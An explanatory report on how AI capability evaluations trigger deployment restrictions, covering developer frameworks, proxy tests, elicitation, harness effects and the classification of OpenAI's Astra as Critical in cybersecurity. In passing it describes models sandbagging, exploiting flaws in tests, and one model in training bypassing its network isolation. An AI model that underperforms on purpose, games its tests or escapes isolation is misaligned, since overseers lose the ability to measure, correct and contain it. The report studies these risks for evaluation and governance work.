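# Deployment restrictions triggered by AI capability evaluations, and the risks they miss

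## Capability thresholds and the restrictions attached to them

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" in cybersecurity under its own safety rules, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The company planned to widen access over the following weeks to all approved customers of the same security program.

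Developers of the most capable AI models test them, before release and often during training, for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's systems. When the results reach a level the developer has described in advance, the developer restricts deployment by limiting who may use the model and for what. Companies began writing such rules voluntarily in 2023. Lawmakers in the European Union and some American states have since begun to require them of the largest developers.

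A capability evaluation tests what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. A model that could write a working attack on a bank's servers has that capability even if it refuses whenever a user asks for one. A capability threshold is a specified level of ability that calls for added safeguards or limits on access. The trigger is the rule that links a measurement to an action, such as treating a model as dangerous and withholding it from the public if it completes a particular set of attacks.

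A trigger can fail in two ways. In a false negative, the test puts a model below the threshold when its real ability is above it, and the developer releases it without the safeguards it needed. In a false positive, the test puts a model above the threshold when its real ability is below it, and people with good uses for it lose access or meet refusals. Restrictions can hinder legitimate work. Many of the people who defend computer networks were running into high refusal rates in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Users who meet refusals can complain to the developer, but a false negative is harder to notice, because a weak model and a strong one whose ability the testers failed to draw out produce the same low score.

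### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold: those set on the computation used to train a model, on the model's capabilities, and on the risk it poses.

Training compute is the easiest of these to measure, and developers can forecast it early in development. The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider then has extra duties, including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. But compute is only a loose guide to what a model can do, so Koessler and colleagues would use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

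One example of a capability threshold is OpenAI's "High" level in biology. *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main set of rules on dangerous capabilities, assigns this level to a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", enough to let them create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the person could have got anyway, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. The definition contains no number, so somebody has to choose tests to represent it and decide what score counts as "High".

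In its simplest form, risk is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. To take invented figures, if releasing a model raised the chance of a biological attack by 0.01 percentage points, and the attack would kill 100,000 people, the expected toll of the release would be 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10 deaths. A risk threshold would set the highest acceptable toll. Koessler and colleagues cite limits of this kind from other industries. Under an American aviation rule, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Nobody can yet estimate comparable figures for AI with much confidence, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds to help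 set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a release.

Restricting access to a model reduces risk without changing what the model can do. If a developer withdraws a model from the public and gives it only to fifty vetted security firms, it is less likely to reach someone who would misuse it. Capability is therefore an imperfect proxy for risk. The likelihood of harm depends partly on how many people want to do harm, their access to the model, and the state of society's defenses, and a capability test measures none of these.

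### What a crossing sets off

The mildest consequence is that the developer adds safeguards and releases the model anyway. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Claude's developer Anthropic lists the safeguards for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, block dangerous exchanges. Staff and paid outsiders look for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its limits. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards.

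Limiting access to vetted users is a stronger measure. OpenAI's program for security professionals, Daybreak, had two tiers when Axios described it in August 2026. Daybreak Blue gave its members GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, without the system-level guardrails on cybersecurity. Daybreak Red gave its members GPT-5.6-Cyber, for confirming that exploits work and for more advanced vulnerability research. In this program, vetting replaces safeguards, so vetted users get a less restricted model than the public does.

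Crossing a threshold can also delay a release. In August 2026, OpenAI held back Astra, then its forthcoming flagship, after concluding that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI also restricts use inside the company. If a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI's rules require safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before staff use it on a large scale, whether or not it is released publicly. A model with such skills might get around the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring that keep it in check. Since the summer of 2026, the company has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

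The most severe restriction is a halt to training. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company must stop further development until it has specified and put in place safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

Two models with the same rating can have very different release restrictions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a few vetted customers. In October 2026 it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rates Critical in cybersecurity, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to developers, with the protections it had built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The rating therefore determines how strong the safeguards must be, but the developer still chooses how many people get the model.

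Developers also pause work on models for reasons unrelated to capability thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days because a model in training had bypassed its network isolation, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. Anthropic later delayed the first training phase of its next model from November to January to strengthen its security and alignment work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

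### If-then commitments

This kind of promise is usually called an if-then commitment. If a model shows a specified ability, the developer promises to have specified safeguards in place or to hold the model back. These commitments appeal to people who disagree about how soon dangerous abilities will arrive, because they can still agree on what to do at that point, and a company that thinks the danger is remote gives up little by signing.

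METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, introduced the idea of such company policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

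According to the same survey, all twelve policies describe some safeguards for deployment. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for stopping a release, and eight state conditions for stopping development. Only seven commit the company to tests that try to bring out a model's full ability. This last figure matters because an if-then commitment takes effect only when someone establishes that its condition has been met, and a half-hearted test will seldom establish that.

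### The levels in use

| Developer | Policy | Levels | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | High and Critical | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Separately described thresholds, among them CB-1 (known types of chemical and biological weapons) and CB-2 (novel ones) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
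| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (as of December 2025) | Critical capability levels | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |

Companies often revise the documents that set these thresholds. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but was still applying its April 2025 version in late October. Anthropic's current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other companies do not.

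Companies define their capability thresholds differently. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. The companies also assume different users. OpenAI considers a novice, while Anthropic considers a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs. Two companies could therefore find the same abilities in the same model and reach different verdicts without either making a mistake.

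Some thresholds contain numbers, especially those for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic explains that if ordinary progress multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or multiplying the scale by 81 (9 × 9). Even with numbers, a threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic must also judge whether automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and by the time anyone observes such a speed-up, the capability behind it will already have been in use for a while.

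Some dangers have no threshold. OpenAI sets High and Critical levels for a capability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can measure it. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and the ability to undermine safeguards do not qualify, though both could make measurements of all the other capabilities unreliable. OpenAI places them under "Research Categories", where it studies them and prescribes some responses.

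### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act now call for a written framework from the largest developers. The EU AI Act does this through a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

The European Code and the Californian law let developers set their own capability thresholds. According to the text quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the Code requires signatories to define "appropriate" risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model has reached. The Californian law requires a large developer to publish and comply with its framework, and to describe how it defines and assesses the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". Neither passage specifies what level of capability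 is too high. The EU's only fixed number, 10^25 operations, determines which models the extra duties cover.

OpenAI's response to both laws supports this. The company kept its own capability thresholds, although the laws led it to count smaller disasters. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three tiers for cybersecurity, and the description of Tier 3 repeats the company's own definition of Critical almost word for word. The new framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

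In September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's May 2026 framework had no tier above that level, so a fourth tier seems due under the Code's wording, unless OpenAI has added one since.

AI company leaders have also called for common limits. Mathur reports that Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block the release, or even the training, of a model whose risks they found unacceptable. OpenAI's leaders have proposed capability thresholds that all developers would share, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. For now, each developer sets its own thresholds and does much of the testing itself.

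### The comparison with epidemics

Health authorities have long used similar rules. In an epidemic, a government may close schools or ban large gatherings once the number of recorded cases passes a set figure. Recorded cases are fewer than infections because many infected people never take a test. Epidemiologists call the share of infections that surveillance records the ascertainment rate. If that rate is one in four, a rule set to take effect at 50 recorded cases takes effect at 200 infections. If testing gets worse, the same rule takes effect even later.

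A capability trigger has the same weakness. Testers record only the ability they managed to draw out of the model, and a more patient or better-equipped user may draw out more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. A health authority that knows it records about a quarter of infections can set its trigger at 12 recorded cases if it wants to act at about 50 infections. A developer could make the same correction only if it knew how much its tests had missed.

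## How test results become a release decision

Before restricting a model, a developer describes how a harm could occur, defines a threshold, and picks tests to stand in for the harmful act. After the developer runs and scores the tests, experts interpret the scores and company leaders classify the model. The classification determines which safeguards and access limits the model needs. A mistake at any of these steps can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

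### Threat models and the wording of thresholds

A threat model sets out who might try to cause the harm, what they would have to do, and where most of them would get stuck. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on AI developers' practices, calls these sticking points "bottlenecks". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested and safeguarded its flagship model, identifies laboratory skill as one of the main bottlenecks for biological weapons. Novices lack the know-how that scientists gain by running experiments and seldom write down.

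If the experts choose the wrong bottleneck, they can underestimate the risk. A model might fail a test of inventing new biological threats and still help an attacker with something nobody thought to test. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an attacker could also combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical details, when neither would get past the bottleneck alone. The experts can also overestimate the risk, because someone who learns everything he needs from a model may still have no laboratory or materials.

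The developer then has to define the danger in writing. OpenAI's Critical level in biology, for example, covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or that completes the whole engineering process without human help. A model can do a good deal of harm and still fall below a threshold this demanding, but a looser definition would cover models that provide little beyond what is in a textbook.

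### Proxy tests and their scores

Developers use proxy tests, measurable tasks that stand in for the harmful act, because they cannot ask novices to build a weapon and see whether the model helps. To assess whether Astra reached the High level in biology, OpenAI gave it four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. The table shows OpenAI's reported results and the score it treats as a sign of High capability.

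| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Level that indicates High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Unwritten know-how and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The levels in the last column come from human experts. For the know-how test, OpenAI uses 80%, the score that a consensus of experts achieved. For the other tests, it uses roughly the 80th percentile, a score that only one expert in five would beat. The groups were small, with 36 people for the virology test, 19 for the published protocols and 12 for the unpublished ones. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on the top two or three scores, so recruiting a slightly stronger or weaker group could change the level noticeably.

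Whether Astra reaches the 80% level on the know-how test depends on how the testers score refusals. OpenAI trains its models to decline dangerous questions, and Astra declined or sidestepped 16 of the 60 questions in this test. It answered 38 correctly, which gives a score of 63.3% if refusals count as failures. If they count as correct, the score rises to 90% (54 of 60). SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra's biological abilities, leaves refused questions out of its own scores, a method that would give 86% (38 of 44). Counting refusals as failures makes the score too low, because a user who got around the refusals might obtain the answers, but counting them all as correct makes it too high if Astra would have answered some of those questions incorrectly.

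A model can also score too high by exploiting a flaw in the test. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to identify which proteins in each group of five would bind. Some interim versions of the model inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that each group contained only one that did. In another retired test, a computer program scored the model's DNA designs, and no laboratory experiment checked the scores. OpenAI came to worry that a strong model might score well by reproducing the program's mistakes.

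Grading can go wrong too. SEC-bench Pro, a public test of how well models find software flaws, came with an automatic grader that could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, so OpenAI added a second AI agent to check the work.

### Rule-out tests

Developers often want to show that a model is below a threshold. They can use a rule-out test, in which the model's failure counts as evidence that it has not reached the threshold. The test must be no harder than the harmful act, and preferably easier, so that a model that fails the test would probably fail at the act too.

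One of OpenAI's rule-out tests for the Critical level in biology concerns SHP2, a well-studied human protein. The model sees laboratory measurements for about half of a set of small changes to the protein and must predict the rest. OpenAI considers this a more constrained problem than designing something new, so a poor result suggests that the model cannot do the harder task either. Astra scored 0.40, where 1 is perfect prediction, and OpenAI had set the threshold for concern at 0.60. Astra also scored below the thresholds on the other three tests for the Critical level, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. OpenAI acknowledges that these thresholds are hard to set, and for three of the four tests it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

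A failed test is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a passed one. A model that passes without cheating or recalling the answer has shown it can do the task, while a failure shows only that the model did not do it with the tools, instructions and number of attempts the testers gave it. It may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, misread the question, run out of time or underperformed on purpose. On the retired protein-binding test, Astra scored 0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Astra is more capable overall, so its score may reflect the test's format or Astra's approach more than a lack of ability.

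Suppose developers test 200 models for a dangerous ability that 100 of them have. The testers draw out the ability in 70 of those 100, and 5 of the other models pass because they saw the answers in training. Of the 75 models that pass, 70 have the ability, so a pass correctly indicates the ability 93% of the time. Of the 125 that fail, 30 also have it, so a fail correctly indicates its absence only 76% of the time. A fail would be even less reliable if the testers drew out the ability less often.

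But even when a model passes a test without cheating, the developer can conclude only that it can no longer rule out the danger. The test is easier than causing the harm, so a pass does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that starts with the cheapest tests. A developer first compares the new model with an older one already considered safe. If the new model is stronger, the developer tests whether it removes particular bottlenecks. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can add safeguards as a precaution or simulate large parts of the threat from end to end, for instance by giving novices a series of laboratory tasks with and without the model.

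A model's failure on a test can also go out of date. A model that cannot get past a bottleneck with today's tools may get past it with tools released a few months later.

### Expert judgment, classification and restriction

Experts then decide whether the scores meet the threshold as worded. They may underestimate the model's capabilities if they attribute a low score to the model when poor testing caused it, or overestimate them if they assume that a model that answers written questions like an expert can enable a novice to do expert laboratory work. They may also have a stake in the result, which is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the teams that assess a model and those that develop it.

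At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders, who are also responsible for its commercial success, make the final decision. For Astra's launch, the group had an internal report on the safeguards, but OpenAI published only a summary of it.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the developer can classify the model as above the threshold as a precaution. OpenAI did this with Astra in biology, where the model exceeded the indicative level on three of the four tests in the table when refusals were counted as correct. The company suspects that two of those three tests are now too easy to distinguish between its newest models, and says that laboratory studies with novices may change the classification.

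Even a correct classification can lead to the wrong restriction if the safeguards are too weak to stop a determined user or so strict that they block legitimate work.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every level of severity in many hardened critical systems, meaning those with strong protections switched on. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry out the attack from start to finish.

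On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra. Its staff had concluded this the night before, based on internal tests over the previous few days and expert assessments. The announcement contained no test score. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, and set up monitoring wherever the model could act through tools, including in training and testing. It took these steps 25 days before deciding that Astra had reached the threshold.

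Astra's most striking score was 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets five attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. One complete success earns full marks for that flaw, so Astra could score 100% without succeeding on every attempt. It scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

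OpenAI treated this score with caution because the flaws were already public and Astra might have learned about them in training, a problem testers call contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. Even a score of 100% without contamination would not have met the definition of Critical, because the model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, while OpenAI's condition concerns flaws that nobody has reported.

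To deal with the contamination, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reported that Astra produced working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far less output. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. This was better evidence, since Astra could not have memorized flaws that nobody had yet reported. But all of it came from one piece of software, and the test was not designed to measure how well a model finds new flaws.

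OpenAI's security experts then ran longer trials on widely used software, including a hardened browser and the core of a hardened operating system. They gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard research tools and web access, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could step in for safety and to check results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. The setup was meant to test whether Astra could work "without human intervention", because in most research of this kind a person points the AI toward promising places and away from dead ends.

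Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so the result might have overstated the danger. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

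The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's findings may differ from OpenAI's partly because Irregular tested without access to the public internet, while OpenAI's experts allowed it. The two groups may also have defined "hardened" differently.

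On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. Its explanation closely follows the condition about unknown flaws in many protected systems. OpenAI based the decision on the evidence as a whole, and no single score could have settled it. The perfect score was suspect, the newer test covered one program, and the experts' published results covered two hardened targets, while the definition requires "many". OpenAI had to judge that a model able to break into these two could break into many others. That seems reasonable, particularly as Irregular found successful attacks on phones, browsers and cloud databases. But a company that read "many" and "hardened" more strictly could have left Astra at High on the same results.

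### The access tiers that followed

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with stronger versions of its usual safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Vetted defenders were to get that access later through Daybreak Blue, the broader tier of OpenAI's program for security professionals.

What a user can get from the same model depends heavily on their tier. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders use these exploits to check whether a flaw is a real danger. For simulated attacks on a client's own network, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Blue members still face some limits, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cybersecurity requests. Users whose accounts look risky get a stricter version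 that refuses most requests with both defensive and offensive uses.

OpenAI acknowledged that these restrictions would prevent some businesses and agencies from fixing weaknesses in their systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company warned that its monitors might also wrongly stop other work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, had the narrowest release. In November, OpenAI gave it only to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the more advanced tier. On the same day, the company opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated High, to all Daybreak Red customers, The Indian Express reports. Within this tier, the higher-rated model went to fewer customers. OpenAI has good reason to want defenders to have the newer model eventually, since its researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the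 Firefox browser that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity.

### When proxy tests overstate the danger

OpenAI's biology tests are based on the idea that a model that gives expert answers to laboratory questions can make up for a novice's lack of skill. Hong and colleagues tested this idea in a randomized trial, published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

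If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages correspond to four and five people. So few participants finished that the trial provides little evidence about whether AI helps novices complete the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical single task by about 1.4. The uncertainty range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

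The trial is still a useful check on written tests. The gap between the two groups was much smaller than it should have been if expert answers readily turned novices into competent experimenters. This suggests that developers who rely on written tests alone may restrict models that offer novices limited practical help. But the participants used models from mid-2025, more than a year older than Astra, so their results cannot show how much a newer model would help.

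Trials like this have their own sources of error. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a negative result may reflect the experiment's design or too few participants, and that a model might still be dangerous in a slightly different scenario. Even a clear benefit in a trial could exaggerate the benefit to attackers, because organizers typically give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which attackers would have to find for themselves.

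### The US government's limits of June 2026

Governments can restrict a model without any of these steps. In June 2026, Anthropic took down two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a few days after unveiling them, to comply with President Trump's directive barring foreign nationals from using them. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, about 20 at first, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

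Officials had some grounds for concern about the models' capabilities. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws, an ability that malicious hackers could exploit. Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing, had also done research on Fable. But AsiaOne's account of the directive includes no test score or capability threshold. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary scheme for the government to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but its details were unfinished when the limits took effect.

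Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action that took Fable offline. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company who could have the newest models, without a law or a process. Both were critics of the policy, and the government may have had unpublished evidence.

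OpenAI said its own measurements showed that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. It still accepted the limits as a temporary step, citing uncertainty about what the model might do in combination with other tools.

The order in which the government lifted its limits also makes it unlikely that they depended on capability alone. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the more powerful model, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as a safer version, stayed offline. Officials may have been weighing who would use each model, since vetted defenders are less likely than the general public to misuse one. On the public evidence, the June limits rested on warnings and official judgment, and nobody outside the government could check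 what result would have changed the decision.

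## Weak elicitation and the scores it produces

A model that fails a test might have succeeded with a better prompt, more tools or more time, so its score is a lower bound on what it can do. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers measure and what a capable user could obtain.

Suppose testers try three ways of getting a model to solve a set of hacking tasks, and it solves 20%, 35% and 40% of them. They report 40%. If a user later finds a fourth way that gets the model to solve 60%, the reported score was 20 points too low, and the testers could not have known this from their own results.

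In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, as long as the prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. On this definition it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because nobody can try every prompt.

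A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an upper limit on what users could do with it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how a developer might get one. Testers stand in for the users the developer is worried about. If the testers are at least as capable as those users and still fail, the users will probably fail too. A score of 40% can then be both a lower bound on the model's ability and an upper bound on what those users will get out of it, but it is an upper bound only if the testers tried at least as hard as the users would.

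### Refusals and prompts

Safety training can lower a score by making the model decline questions it could answer. This may have happened when Astra refused parts of the laboratory know-how test. To avoid this, a developer can test a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

According to Redwood Research, this method is convenient because developers can use one helpful-only version of a model for many different tests. That version may still hold back, either because the rest of its training might have made it averse to dangerous tasks or because it might underperform on purpose. Including some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training would probably remove the aversion. The developer has to pay for this extra training and then guard a version of the model that will help anyone with anything.

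Outside testers who cannot get a helpful-only version of a model have to rely on jailbreaks. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that people regularly discover new jailbreaks, so today's give only a lower bound on what a user might extract.

The wording of a prompt matters even when the model doesn't refuse. In research from 2022 that Greenblatt and colleagues cite, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking the same question in several ways, such as how someone would synthesize a compound and then what the procedure for creating it is. This is quick and cheap when the answer is a paragraph, but when each attempt takes hours, every new wording requires another expensive set of runs.

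### Tools and harnesses

A language model by itself only produces text. To search the web, run a program or keep track of a long task, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Testers who leave out a tool that users have will underestimate what the model can do. Adding tools takes work, because testers have to build an environment that lets the tools function and contains whatever the model does with them.

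Results on ARC-AGI-3, a general reasoning test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games, show how much the harness can affect a model's score. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The harnesses differed mainly in what information they kept for Astra between requests. Models like Astra write out private reasoning before they act. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the private reasoning, and when the record grows too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a method called compaction.

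ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives each run's score and its cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
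| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

At the same reasoning effort, scores in the two harnesses differ by about 36 to 80 points. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Where Astra solved a game in both harnesses at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) and were about 3.7 times as fast.

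OpenAI had described the same problem about five weeks earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness cut off the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

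ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, because testing under the same conditions makes models from different companies comparable, but a developer deciding on a release has a different purpose. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so ordinary customers already had the stronger setup. A safety test in the weaker one would have measured the model in a setup that few of them were using.

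Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only the lower score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement but a much smaller one.

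A harness that deletes a model's reasoning would probably also lower its score on a dangerous task such as attacking a computer network over many hours, because the model has to remember what it has tried. Only a separate test could establish by how much, since the 37-point difference in the games can't simply be added to a score in hacking or biology. The games themselves don't measure danger. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and a model that plays them perfectly may be no use to someone making a weapon.

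*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured the effect of harnesses more systematically. It tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files, with three attempts per question. The simplest of the three harnesses let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a full plan before it started.

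On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst harness when runs affected by a software fault are excluded, and by 14 points when they count as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy differed by only 6 points. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the structured harnesses on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the harness. On the easier questions, Opus did best with the simple loop. A developer that tests each new model with the harness that suited the last one may therefore miss much of its ability.

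The simple harness had a different set of web tools, which may account for part of the difference. Starace also ran all the models with reasoning mode off, which a serious attacker would not do.

Building a good harness takes skilled labor. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its research on the length of tasks AI can complete, and less on the others. A company with a new model every few months might have to do this for each kind of danger it tests for.

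### Token budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on each attempt, because tokens cost money. Until late 2025 this made little difference in hacking tests, since models tended to get stuck early and fail even with a larger budget. But *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, did the study with Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

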